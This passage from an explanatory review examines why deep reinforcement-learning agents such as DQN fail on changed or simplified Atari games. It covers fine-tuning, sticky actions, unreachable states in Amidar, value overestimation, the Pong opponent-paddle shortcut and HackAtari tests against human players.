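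In the timed game, the default agent's score fell from 265 to 117, which is even odder. Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues describe the game's dynamics as identical to ordinary Breakout, with the display showing seconds instead of the score. The player has to clear one wall as fast as possible, but for an agent that collects points, good play is much the same. The fresh agents scored only 72, so a comparison with them alone would have made transfer look like a great success.

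Other variations do need a new policy. In Kansky and colleagues' middle-wall game, a player who returns every ball but never aims will keep hitting the ball into the wall. Heavier traffic in Freeway has different gaps, so an agent that recognised every vehicle would still need to learn when to cross. An agent can score low on these variations even if it reads the screen correctly, because it has learned a set of responses and not a way of working out new ones.

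The steerable ball fits neither group, because the old policy still worked but a better one was available. The transferred agent scored 212, or 80 percent of its usual score. The fresh agent scored 420 because it had learned to steer the ball.

On this reading, the raised paddle should be a recognition problem, because following the ball from side to side works at any height, though the agent has slightly less time to react. A translator like Gamrian and Goldberg's could test directly for recognition failures. If a policy recovered when the translator drew the wide cannon as a narrow one, the failure would lie in recognition. A translator couldn't help an agent that needed to aim around a wall.

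*Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024) suggests that most Atari modes change the game's dynamics without adding new visible objects. If so, needing a new policy would be the more common problem. But some of the worst losses, such as those with the wide cannon and the hidden bricks, don't fit this pattern.

### Regularization and fine-tuning

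If a network fits its training game too closely, one remedy is to make close fitting harder. Farebrother and colleagues borrowed two standard methods from image recognition. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, so that no decision can depend on a single one. L2 regularization adds a penalty for large weights to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda \sum_i w_i^2$$

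Here *L* is DQN's usual loss, the *w*'s are the network's weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Under simple gradient descent with learning rate η, the penalty multiplies each weight by (1 − 2ηλ) at every step, in addition to the usual update from *L*. Weights on parts of the screen where nothing ever happens therefore shrink toward zero instead of keeping their random starting values.

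The two methods together improved the default-trained agents' scores on the other Freeway modes, but the scores stayed well below what is possible in those modes. Results elsewhere were mixed, and in Breakout with hidden bricks, the regularized agents did worse than ordinary ones. Regularization also lowered scores on the default game, which may be one reason why Atari researchers seldom used it. Because they trained and tested on the same game, they saw these lower scores but not the improvement on other modes.

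The benefit was much clearer when Farebrother and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on the new mode. A regularized network trained on the default game reached 25.4 after another 50 million frames on Freeway m1d0, while a DQN trained from scratch on that mode for 50 million frames averaged 4.8. The fine-tuned network had trained for twice as long in total, but Rainbow-IQN needed 200 million frames on m1d0 to reach about the same level. Ordinary networks also improved with fine-tuning, but more slowly.

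Farebrother and colleagues argue that regularization leads the network to learn more general features, which it can then adapt. In Freeway, the regularized agent may also do better simply because it gets across more often at the start, which gives it rewards to learn from right away. A fresh agent moves at random and almost never crosses ten lanes, so it goes a long time without reward. The agent trained on the default mode without regularization has the same problem on m1d0, where it scores 0.2.

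Fine-tuning can also work without regularization. Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues used none, and gave their default-trained agents 10 million frames on each new version, a twentieth of what the reference agents had. On Freeway m1d0, the score rose from 0.4 to 23.6, while a fresh agent trained for the same 10 million frames scored 5.9. Fine-tuned agents beat fresh agents with the same number of frames on 67 of the 69 non-default versions. By contrast, when shapes were added to Breakout's background, fine-tuning an A3C agent was no faster than starting again.

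The m1d0 result also shows that a zero-shot score can be a poor measure of what an agent has learned. The agent scored only 0.4 but was most of the way to a good policy. But on a Freeway version with still thicker traffic, where a hit sends the chicken back to the kerb, the default agent scored 0 both before and after fine-tuning, while an agent trained there from the start reached 27.3.

### Training on several versions

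Fine-tuning adapts an agent after the game has changed. Another approach is to vary the game from the start of training, so that the network can't rely on any one version. In *Investigating Multi-Task Pretraining and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Taiga, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) trained each agent on several versions of one Atari game, then fine-tuned it on versions it had not seen. They used IMPALA, a method from the same family as A3C.

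The total amount of training data was fixed, so agents trained on more versions saw less of each, but they still generalized better. An agent that has played with both wide and narrow cannons can't identify its cannon by width, so it has to find a feature that works for both. More practice on a single version doesn't require the agent to find such a feature.

Taiga and colleagues found that the advantage of training on several versions of a game could persist after 200 million frames of fine-tuning on a new one, as much data as researchers normally use to train an Atari agent from scratch. They take this as a sign that such training gives the network a better internal representation of the game, not just a better starting policy.

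What the network learns to represent also seems to matter across different games. In *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a large image network on 10 million moments of play from 50 Atari games, using several training objectives. Objectives that taught it to pick out objects and follow how things change over time helped in a wide range of new environments. Objectives tied to a particular task, such as predicting its rewards, helped only in environments similar to the training games, and a standard DQN learns from rewards alone.

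Training on more versions of a game requires the network to hold more. Taiga and colleagues found that larger networks were essential for good performance as the number of training versions grew, although most Atari research still used small ones. Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues had even reduced the number of filters in theirs to save computing time. That did little harm on the default games, but a network with just enough capacity for one version of a game may have little left for anything that would help with another.

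## Situations in the same game that the agent never reached in training

An agent can fail even when the game's graphics, layout and rules are unchanged, because it is in a situation it never reached while playing in training. Ordinary tests on Atari games rarely reveal this, since the games vary little from one run to the next.

### A game that repeats itself

The Atari 2600 had no true source of randomness. Hausknecht and Stone (2015) explain in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* how programmers got around this. Each cartridge held a fixed starting number for its random sequence, but the game drew from the sequence on every frame, even during the title screen. People never press start after exactly the same delay, so they got a different game each time. A program that always starts playing on the same frame gets the same game, and the same sequence of actions always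 leads to the same result.

A player could therefore score well by memorizing a list of button presses. A search program called the Brute, which *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* describes, does almost this. It stores every sequence of play it has tried in a branching tree and keeps a separate value for each sequence. In a deterministic game, an action taken at a given point always has the same outcome, so the Brute needs to try it only once. It follows the best path so far, with an occasional random action to look for a better one. It never learns what a screen looks like, because its past actions alone determine where it is. In an earlier comparison, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 Atari games.

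DQN chooses its actions from the screen, so it can't just follow a fixed list of actions. But once it has stopped exploring, it takes much the same route each time it plays and sees much the same screens. A high score might mean only that it has learned good responses to those screens.

### Changing where play begins

The simplest countermeasure is to make the agent wait at the start of the game. In the 2015 evaluation of DQN, each test game began with up to 30 "no-op" actions, which do nothing. This changes the timing of later events, though *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* notes that it has no effect in Freeway. After these actions, the game is still deterministic, and methods like the Brute still do well.

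*Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nair, Srinivasan et al., 2015) introduced a harder test called human starts. In each game, the agent took over from 100 positions taken from recordings of a professional player, and its score included only the points it earned from there. The table compares DQN's scores with the professional's under both protocols.

| Game | DQN: no-op → human starts | Professional: no-op → human starts |
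|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 740 → 133 | 1,676 → 1,540 |
| Asterix | 6,012 → 125 | 8,503 → 7,536 |
| Wizard of Wor | 3,393 → 246 | 4,757 → 4,556 |
| Breakout | 401 → 304 | 32 → 28 |
| Freeway | 30 → 26 | 30 → 26 |
| Assault | 3,359 → 3,332 | 1,496 → 629 |

In Amidar, DQN's score fell by 82 percent while the professional player's fell by 8 percent, so the new starting positions still offered nearly as many points. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN did worse than random play. It kept most of its score in Breakout and Freeway, perhaps because those games go through similar situations no matter who is playing.

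Researchers usually report such scores on a scale where random play is 0 percent and the professional's score is 100 percent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) reports that DQN's median over 49 games is 93.5 percent with no-op starts and 47.5 percent with human starts. The two medians are not strictly comparable, because games lasted up to 5 minutes with no-op starts and up to 30 with human starts, and the professional's score changed too. In Assault, DQN's percentage rose from 246 to 685 although its score hardly changed, because the professional's score had more than halved.

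Some variants of DQN did better from human starts. The median score of van Hasselt and colleagues' Double DQN was 114.7 percent with no-op starts and 88.4 percent with human starts, which they took as a sign that its solutions "do not exploit the determinism of the environments". Nair and colleagues trained a version of DQN with 100 copies playing in parallel. It beat ordinary DQN on 31 of 49 games with no-op starts and on 41 with human starts, possibly because the copies had encountered more varied situations. But its score in Amidar fell from 1,190 with no-op starts to 189 with human starts.

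### Disturbing the route during play

After a random starting point, the agent still controls every action. Hausknecht and Stone compared ways of interfering with play, using two agents whose networks came from simulated evolution. One had evolved in deterministic games and was known to memorize action sequences. The other had evolved with a random action inserted about once in every 200 choices. A good method would lower the first agent's score but not the second's.

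The tests ran both agents on 61 games. Waiting for up to 499 frames at the start disrupted the memorizing agent but also badly hurt the other agent. Random actions during play ruined the memorizing agent even when only one action in 200 was random. Repeating the previous action at random moments did the same damage to the memorizing agent and had very little effect on the other.

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2018) built this last idea into the Arcade Learning Environment as "sticky actions". If the agent chooses action *a* at time *t*, the game carries out

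$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 0.75 \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } 0.25 \end{cases}$$

With sticky actions, the emulator has a 25 percent chance of repeating the previous action on each frame, so a new action usually takes effect within a frame or two. This delay matters little to a player who watches the screen, but it breaks a memorized sequence of actions. A sequence with 20 changes of action runs exactly on time in only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 percent, of attempts. Sticky actions are also less disruptive than random ones. In Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid, one random action can send the player over the edge, but an agent can cancel a sticky action in time.

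The table shows scores after 50 million frames of training, with and without sticky actions.

| Game | The Brute: normal → sticky | DQN: normal → sticky |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beamrider | 1,132 → 428 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 673 → 687 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute scored twice as much as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders. With them, its scores collapsed while DQN's barely changed, so DQN evidently doesn't need a fixed list of actions to play well. But the DQN agents in the right-hand column had trained with sticky actions, so their scores don't show how an agent trained in the deterministic game would perform with them. Sticky actions also push the agent only slightly off its usual route, into situations it probably meets many times in training.

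### Three kinds of state

In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty and colleagues divide a game's states into on-policy, off-policy, and unreachable. The agent reaches on-policy states in its own play with probability above some tiny threshold. Only a different policy would lead to off-policy states, and no policy can lead to unreachable ones. A screen of random pixels fits none of these categories, because the game's rules don't define what would happen next.

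Each kind of state has its own test. An agent passes if, in every state *s* of that kind,

$$|\hat v(s) - v_\pi(s)| < \delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad v^*(s) - v_\pi(s) < \beta$$

Here *v̂*(*s*) is the return the agent expects, *v*<sub>π</sub>(*s*) is the return it actually gets, and *v*\*(*s*) is the best possible return. The tolerances δ and β are small, so the agent must predict its own return accurately and play nearly as well as possible. Meeting these conditions is called repetition in on-policy states, interpolation in off-policy states, and extrapolation in unreachable states. For interpolation and extrapolation, the conditions must hold for every possible first action, including ones the agent would not choose.

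Witty and colleagues illustrate the need for the third test with a grid on which the agent must move right at every step. The agent can never get to the upper left corner, though it could still reach the goal if placed there. If it stores a separate value for each square in a table, then with enough exploration it could visit every reachable square and pass the first two tests perfectly without learning anything about the corner. Unreachable states are also useful in practice because an outside tester can be sure that the agent never saw them in training.

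Ordinary training gives an agent little reason to learn to act well in states it doesn't normally visit. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) points out that once the agent has found the best policy for its one task, such learning would be wasted effort and could use up network capacity. Both this paper and *Explore-Go* (2024) keep the distinction between reachable and unreachable states, and apply it to the states in which test games begin.

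### Five changes to Amidar

Witty and colleagues rebuilt Amidar so that they could produce unreachable states by setting any part of the game directly. The player walks along a grid of 88 line segments and earns a reward for covering each one for the first time. Five enemies patrol the grid on a fixed timetable, regardless of what the player does, and touching one ends the game.

The agent was a more advanced version of the original DQN. It used Double DQN's training rule and a "dueling" network, which estimates the value of a situation separately from the advantage of each action. It also replayed its most informative experiences more often. Its training score levelled off after about 50 million actions.

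To create off-policy states, the researchers let a person or another trained agent play the first part of a game, or had the agent take 10 or 20 random actions partway through. To create unreachable states, they made one of five changes to the game before play began. They also trained a separate agent on each change to check how hard the changed game was to learn. The last column shows each of these agents' scores as a percentage of the baseline.

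| Change | What the researchers did | Agent trained on the change |
|---|---|---|
| Segment added | Put one new vertical segment in a random place | 94% |
| Player moved | Started the player on a random free spot away from enemies | 90% |
| Segments filled | Marked one to four segments as already covered | 77% |
| Enemy shifted | Moved one enemy up to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| Enemies removed | Took away one to four enemies | 14% |

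Most of these states combine familiar parts in a way that can't occur. For example, the agent has often seen covered segments, but never with the player and all the enemies still at their starting positions.

In one pair of games, filling a single segment cut the agent's reward by an order of magnitude, even though it left the player closer to finishing the level. Filling segments and moving the player hurt performance the most overall. In those games the agent mostly stood still, and it often met an enemy before covering a single segment.

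### Why an agent might stand still

The agent always expected more reward than it got in off-policy and unreachable states. In the normal game, its errors were small, and it overestimated about as often as it underestimated.

One cause of overestimation is the step that picks the highest Q-value. Suppose five actions are equally good, and the network's estimate for each is off by a random amount between −1 and 1. The errors average zero, but the highest estimate will usually belong to an action whose error is positive. For *m* actions, van Hasselt and colleagues show that the expected overestimate is

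$$\frac{m-1}{m+1}$$

which is 0.67 for five actions. The larger the errors, the larger this bias. They also showed, with fitted curves, that a model flexible enough to match all its training points can be further off between them. One would therefore expect a large network to overestimate most in situations it has not seen.

Overestimation can spread during training because DQN's targets include the highest Q-value of the next state. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that DQN overestimated its returns in all 49 games they tested, though by varying amounts. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, scores fell as the estimates rose sharply. DQN also did worse than random play from human starts in several games, including these two. That may be a coincidence, but it would be expected if poor value estimates and poor play in unfamiliar situations go together.

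Double DQN reduces the bias by choosing the next action with the current network and taking its value from the older copy:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q_{\text{old}}\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q(s', a')\big)$$

An action that the current network overrates by chance may get a lower value from the older one. But the two are versions of the same network, so they tend to share errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, report that overestimation persists in Double DQN for this reason. They trained two separate sets of Q-values instead, which reduced overestimation further and gave higher scores on 47 of 57 games. Neither method directly corrects values in states that never occur in training, and the Amidar agent overestimated in such states despite using Double DQN's rule.

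Overestimated Q-values can make an agent stand still. Suppose the network assigns the current state a value of 10, and moving toward the next segment is also worth 10. Waiting one step earns nothing and leaves the player in almost the same state, so with γ at 0.99 its Q-value should be about 9.9. If the network overestimates that value by little more than 1 percent, waiting looks better than moving. The picture hardly changes on the next step, so the same error is likely to recur and the agent waits again.

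In training, each wait would lower this estimate, with targets of 0 + 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, then 9.8, and so on, until moving had the higher estimate. During a test the weights are fixed, so the estimate can stay near 10 however long the player stands there. The agent has earned nothing by the time an enemy arrives, so the whole 10 counts as overestimation.

If this account is right, the agent's failure causes some of the overestimation rather than resulting from it. Witty and colleagues report that value errors were largest where rewards were lowest, and they link good action choices to accurate value estimates. But they divided each error by the reward the agent earned in that condition. Dividing by a lower reward gives a larger result even if the error is the same, which explains part of the pattern.

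### Whether the agent recognised the situation

An agent might stand still because it mistakes a new situation for a familiar one, or because the new situation resembles nothing from training. Witty and colleagues recorded the activity in the network's last layer for both training states and changed states, then measured the distances between them. The states with the worst results, those with a moved player or filled segments, lay farthest from any training state, so the agent did not seem to be confusing them with familiar situations. This correlation doesn't show that the distance caused the failures, but it supports the second explanation.

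Agents trained on each change scored 90 percent of the baseline with a moved player and 77 percent with filled segments. Good scores were therefore possible, which helps rule out another explanation for the failures, that the changed games were harder.

The 14 percent for removed enemies is strange, because fewer enemies should make the game easier. The enemies move on a fixed schedule, so a route that avoids all five also avoids any smaller group of them. The baseline score must therefore still be attainable, and training most likely went wrong. That agent's result is not a useful measure of how difficult the change is.

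The same reasoning applies to filled segments. A player who repeated the original agent's moves without looking at the screen would lose the reward for at most four of the 88 segments. The Brute, which follows a stored route, should therefore have handled this change better than the DQN agent did. The DQN agent failed because it responded to details on the screen that didn't affect which move was right.

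This evidence comes from one rebuilt game, but the human-start results for the original Amidar are similar. An ordinary DQN lost most of its score there when it started from situations a person had reached.

### What made the agents less brittle

Of the three remedies Witty and colleagues tried, varied experience helped most. Starting each training game with 50 random actions almost doubled the agent's total reward, both from human starts and under all five changes. With a shifted enemy, the agent scored nearly as well as one trained on that change. Random actions can only lead to reachable states, so the improvement in unreachable states means that the network had learned something that applied more widely. However, the agent's scores had collapsed without this remedy, so they may still be low even after nearly doubling.

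Smaller networks also helped somewhat. Halving the layers that combine the filters' responses worked best, and removing one of the three filter layers helped mainly when the enemies had changed.

Longer training raised the agent's score in the normal game but left it slightly worse at handling the changes than versions saved after 10 to 40 million actions. DQN agents showed a similar pattern on unfamiliar Freeway modes.

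The researchers also froze the filter layers and retrained the rest of each network for 25 million steps on a version of Amidar in which the enemies move by a different rule. The agents that had coped best with the five changes did not consistently perform best after this retraining. How well an agent handles new situations in one game seems partly separate from how well its features suit a new version of that game.

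### When training without noise works better

Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) found in *Look Around!* that, even if varied experience helps, training in an unpredictable game is not always the best way for an agent to learn to play it. They published the work in 2025 as *The Indoor-Training Effect*, after the idea that a tennis player might learn the basics better indoors, away from the wind.

Researchers wrote small grid versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout and listed every state and the probability of moving from each state to every other. They then added random noise to those probabilities and rescaled them to sum to 1. In the noisy game, Pac-Man and a ghost can sometimes jump to places they couldn't reach by a legal move. One agent trained and played in the noisy game, while another trained in the clean game and played in the noisy one.

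In many of the 60 variations of the three games, the agent trained on the clean game scored higher than the agent trained on the variation itself. This was also true of some changes that a player would notice. For example, agents trained against ghosts that wander at random did better against ghosts that sometimes teleport than agents trained against the teleporting ghosts.

Most of these agents used a table with one value for each action in each state, not a neural network, and trained for 1,000 games. In a noisy game, the same action leads to different results, so each value takes longer to settle. The noise also changed before every game. The agent in the clean game may simply have learned the basics faster, in which case longer training or smaller updates could shrink its advantage.

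Bono and colleagues examined what the agents had explored to explain their results. The agent trained without noise did as well or better when both agents had tried nearly the same actions in the same states, but the agent trained with noise tended to do better when they had explored different parts of the game. This agrees with the Amidar results, since training without noise worked when it still covered the situations that came up in the test.

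In support of this, they report correlations of 0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong between the difference in exploration and the reward gap, which they define as the clean-trained agent's reward minus the other agent's. These correlations should be negative if their explanation is right, so they may have misstated either the definition or the sign.

There is less evidence for DQN. An appendix to the paper reports the same effect for 50 DQN agents, each trained for 10,000 games, but only on the small Pac-Man grids.

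## Simplified games and the shortcuts they reveal

If an agent scores lower on a harder version of a game, it may have learned something that doesn't carry over, or it may be playing sensibly in a game where points are harder to get. A lower score on an easier version mostly rules out the second explanation. Blüml and colleagues call a variation a simplification if people who have practised the original game do at least as well on the variation.

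Easier versions of a game can help distinguish an agent that relies on a shortcut from a skilled one. Suppose, hypothetically, that the score of an agent with a shortcut drops on 90 percent of changed games, whether easier or harder. A skilled agent's score might drop on 80 percent of the harder games, so a drop there hardly distinguishes the two. On easier games, the skilled agent's score might drop only 10 percent of the time, making a drop nine times as likely for the agent with the shortcut. This argument works only if the changed game is easier for the agent as well as for people, which isn't always true.

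### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Pong is the clearest case because researchers have a good idea which cue the agents used. A player scores a point by getting the ball past the other's paddle, and the first to 21 points wins. The agent's score is its points minus its opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) reports that the computer's paddle follows the ball up and down with a small delay. The correlation between their vertical positions is above 0.99.

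Let *b* be the height of the ball, *e* the height of the opponent's paddle and *p* the height of the agent's own. Two simple rules for moving are

$$\text{move toward the ball: } \operatorname{sign}(b - p) \qquad\qquad \text{copy the opponent: } \operatorname{sign}(e - p)$$

where a positive sign means up and a negative one means down. Since *e* stays close to *b* throughout training, both rules nearly always give the same move and earn the same points. Training therefore has little reason to prefer the first. It may even favour the second, because the ball flickers on the Atari's screen and the paddle is a steadier guide.

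Copying the opponent and following the ball lead to different moves once the opponent stops following the ball. In an invented example, the opponent hits the ball at a height of 60 pixels and the ball reaches the agent's side at 110. Normally the opponent drifts toward 110 while the ball travels, so an agent that copies it ends up in the right place. If the opponent freezes after its shot, the copying agent waits at 60 and misses by 50 pixels, even though the ball is visible the whole time.

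Delfosse and colleagues tested agents trained on ordinary Pong against an invisible opponent that still played, and against a "lazy" one that froze after each shot. When they hid the opponent, PPO agents that normally played well fell to about the level of random play, and DQN agents dropped by similar amounts. Blüml and colleagues tested a DQN agent against the lazy opponent, and its score fell from 19 to −15, compared with −21 for random play.

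Hiding the opponent also changes the image, which can be enough to make a policy fail. Freezing the opponent is a better test because every object keeps its usual appearance. However, the frozen paddle and the moving ball form combinations of positions that seldom occur in training, which might cause a network that uses both to fail. Neither study reports a more direct test, which would keep the ball where it is, move the opponent's paddle, and record whether the agent's paddle follows.

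A comparison with fresh agents makes the shortcut the most likely explanation. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) trained PPO agents on ordinary Pong until they scored 16.0. Those agents scored −12.6 against the lazy opponent, while agents trained against it from the start reached 18.1. The lazy version is therefore no harder to learn, and the ball alone must give enough information to play well.

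### Why saliency maps missed the shortcut

A saliency map, or importance map, highlights the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output. A common way to make one is to alter the picture one small patch at a time and measure how much the output changes. For PPO and DQN agents playing Pong, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which seemed reassuring because a good player would watch all three.

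But a map of this kind doesn't show how the network uses each object. An agent could steer by the opponent's paddle and use the ball only to decide when to start moving. Altering any of the three objects would change its output, so the map would highlight them all. An agent that steered by the ball and used the opponent's position to aim its shots could produce much the same map. The maps had always highlighted the opponent's paddle, but aiming was a plausible explanation for that.

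Delfosse and colleagues found the shortcut by building agents whose decisions people can read, which they call SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents). These work in stages:

1. Software reads the objects on the screen, with their positions, sizes and colours, from the console's memory.
2. Fixed formulas compute relations between the objects, such as the vertical distance between two of them.
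3. A small neural network learns by reinforcement learning to choose actions from these relations.
4. A second algorithm converts the trained network into a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action.

In Pong, the tree's tests show that the SCoBot used the relative heights of the two paddles as its cue and largely ignored the ball. The evidence for the pixel networks is less direct. They fail when the same cue is missing, but nobody read the rule from their weights.

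The researchers then deleted the opponent from the SCoBot's list of objects. The new agent played well in ordinary Pong and against the invisible opponent, by hitting steep shots that the opponent struggled to reach. This repair depends on having a list of objects, which a network that learns from pixels lacks. It also requires someone to notice the bad cue and to know that the agent can do without it.

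Training on more varied games doesn't necessarily remove a shortcut. In the platform game CoinRun, which generates new levels automatically, the player is supposed to reach a coin. Delfosse and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents learned to run to the end of the level instead. The layouts varied during training, but the coin was always at the end, and variety helps only if it separates the cue from the goal.

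### Editing the console's memory

Most of these tests use HackAtari, software that changes a game by overwriting values in the console's memory. To do this, the researchers first had to work out what each memory cell does. In Freeway, cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the ten cars, and setting them all to zero turns every car black. Other cells control how the cars move, and giving those the same value makes the cars drive side by side.

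Finding where a game stores a value isn't always enough to change it. Pong keeps the opponent's height in two memory cells, 21 and 50. Only a change to cell 21 moves the paddle, because the game overwrites cell 50 at the next step. To create the lazy opponent, HackAtari writes the opponent's previous height back into memory at every step while the ball is heading for the agent.

Edits can apply at every step, only at the start of a game, or to the reward. The 2024 version of the collection had 50 variations of 16 games, and by 2025 it had more than 224 variations of 33 games. Many of them simplify the game by switching something off, such as enemies or movement, partly because this is easier than adding something new to a program whose code is secret.

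### DQN's scores on easier games

Blüml and colleagues tested six kinds of agent that play from pixels: DQN, three of its descendants (C51, i-DQN and M-DQN), PPO and IMPALA. They trained the PPO agents themselves and took the others from public collections. The agents had trained for 200 million frames on the original games only, with sticky actions. Each then played 30 episodes of every version, spread over three random seeds. The tests covered 17 games with one to four variations each. The main text gives the total number of variations as both 30 and 32, and the appendix lists 32.

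The table shows DQN's scores on 12 of the 15 variations that people also played. The other three, in Amidar, Boxing and Breakout, changed only how objects look.

| Change | DQN: original → changed | People: original → changed | Random play on changed game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix: player becomes Obelix | 10,212 → 3,812 | 1,358 → 20,384 | 2,063 |
| Bank Heist: two police cars replace banks | 1,064 → 0 | 269 → 242 | 0 |
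| Bowling: only the top two pins | 34 → 41 | 110 → 192 | 90 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 18 → 36 | 1 |
| Frostbite: ice floes lined up and still | 5,431 → 198 | 1,373 → 7,540 | 8 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 460 → 2,431 | 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 997 → 674 | 202 |
| Pong: lazy opponent | 19 → −15 | −15 → −12 | −21 |
| River Raid: firing restricted | 14,030 → 757 | 2,407 → 13,223 | 520 |
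| Seaquest: no enemies | 5,916 → 268 | 2,626 → 12,192 | 0 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 238 → 287 | 126 |
| Star Gunner: no mountains | 59,269 → 50,838 | 2,436 → 2,937 | 656 |

DQN lost most of its score in ten of these games. Freeway is perhaps the strangest case, since DQN failed to cross a road where no cars were moving. It had probably learned to wait when a car was in certain places. A parked car never leaves, so the picture stays the same and the agent keeps choosing to wait, much as the Amidar agent stood still in unfamiliar situations.

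The scores depend on where the cars stop, which is consistent with that explanation. When HackAtari stopped them in a different arrangement, PPO scored 39 and M-DQN 40, both better than on the original game. In the arrangement shown in the table, PPO scored 8 and M-DQN less than 1. IMPALA showed the opposite pattern, scoring 11 in the first arrangement and 35 in the one in the table. One stopped car in the wrong place may be enough to block an agent that would otherwise walk straight across.

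In Space Invaders, moving the shields by a single pixel cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 1,314, though many players wouldn't notice the change. The shift is about half a pixel in the network's input, which reduces the screen's 160 columns to 84. DQN may have learned to fire past the edge of a shield or to hide behind it at an exact spot. However, its score on the original game varied widely, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2,305 to 7,020. PPO's score rose from 1,406 to 1,533 with the one-pixel shift and fell only to 1,158 with a three-pixel shift.

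Some variations that people didn't play were just as damaging. DQN's score fell from 32 to −90 in Fishing Derby, where the fish swapped sides, and from 972 to 22 in James Bond, where the player's shots went straight up instead of diagonally. These variations may require a different policy, so the lower scores are weaker evidence that DQN relied on shortcuts.

DQN could also score higher when a game was made easier. When the flying enemies in Star Gunner stayed still, its score rose from 59,269 to 235,031. IMPALA's rose from 166,881 to 878,106, while PPO's fell from 29,288 to 4,244. Trained agents therefore don't always fail on simplified games, although Blüml and colleagues describe the failure as systematic.

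They also conclude that the agents "consistently rely on shortcuts". The scores support this claim less well than the claim that the agents are brittle. In Pong, the agent's play breaks down when a known cue is removed. No one has identified a comparable cue in Frostbite or Space Invaders, where the agents may simply be reacting badly to screens they never saw in training.

### How people compared

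The researchers recruited 160 people online and kept 128 after removing those who stopped playing or had technical trouble, though the main text also gives this number as 134. At least eight people played each game. Players' scores rose on 13 of the 15 variations, substantially on 11. The only clear drop was in Ms. Pac-Man. Scores also fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the new police cars constantly chase the player.

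People's scores in Ms. Pac-Man may have fallen because they were tired or because they had learned a safe route through one maze that didn't work in another. The researchers give an explanation similar to the second one for the agents. People's scores still fell much less than DQN's, by 37 percent compared with 90 percent after subtracting what random play earns.

Some features of the study favored people over the agents. People always played the changed game second, after at least 25 minutes with the original, so practice could explain part of the improvement. Before playing, they read a page that described the change (for Freeway, "All cars are stopped"), even though the consent form referred to unknown changes. They could also keep learning during their 15 minutes on the changed game, while the agents' weights were fixed.

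People also had more room to improve. A DQN that scores 19 in Pong can gain at most 2 points, while the average person was losing by 15. This helps explain why people gained more from easier games, but it can't explain why the agents collapsed.

The way Blüml and colleagues measure change can exaggerate small differences. Their formula is

$$\text{change} = \frac{(M_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{new}}) - (M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}})}{|M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}}|}$$

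where *M* is the player's score and *R* is the score of random play, each on the new or the old version. In Pong, the average person's improvement of 3 points counts as a gain of about 55 percent, because their original score was so close to random play. In Boxing, people scored below random play on both versions, and the formula still gives them a gain of over 50 percent.

Bowling shows the opposite problem. DQN's score rose from 34 to 41 with only the top two pins, but random play earns 90 in that version, so the formula gives a 70 percent drop. The random score of 63 for ordinary Bowling also looks wrong. The published figure is 23, and the 63 has the same confidence interval as PPO's score on another Bowling variation, which suggests a copying error. These problems don't affect the large drops in games like Frostbite and Pong, but the percentages for individual games need checking against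 the raw scores.

### Agents that coped better

IMPALA lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 variations, but its average across all the variations stayed above that of expert human players because it had started so far ahead of them in some games. With the red paddle and ball in Breakout, for example, its score fell from 303 to 76, still more than twice the expert's score of 30.5.

On the other five variations, IMPALA kept at least two-thirds of its score or improved. Its score fell only from 9 to 6 against the lazy opponent in Pong, and from 11,514 to 8,252 in Space Invaders when the shields were moved three pixels to the right. So a network can learn Pong from pixels without depending heavily on the opponent's paddle, though IMPALA played unmodified Pong less well than DQN.

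It isn't clear why IMPALA did better. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its correction for slightly outdated experience, its many parallel players and its smoother updates may have helped. Its network is also larger than DQN's, which could explain the difference. According to the paper's main text, the PPO agents used the same small network as DQN, but the appendix describes an IMPALA-style network. If the appendix is right, PPO failed despite having a network like IMPALA's, which is evidence against that explanation.

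Agents that receive objects instead of raw pixels were more robust in some respects. SCoBots had the smallest overall loss, about 20 percent relative to expert human scores, and lost less than 30 percent on 9 of the 15 variations. Recolouring barely affected the object-based agents, but most gameplay changes still caused large drops.

In River Raid, PPO agents trained with OCCAM, the masking method that replaces each object with a white box on a blank background, handled a visual change much better than a gameplay change. They scored 7,958 on the original game, 7,850 with new colours and 1,677 with restricted firing. In Frostbite, the score fell from 290 to 4 when the ice was still.

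Drawing objects as white boxes solves the problem of recognising them, but a network still has to learn from one version of the game which action suits each arrangement of boxes. Schema Networks avoid this problem too, by working out their actions from rules about objects.

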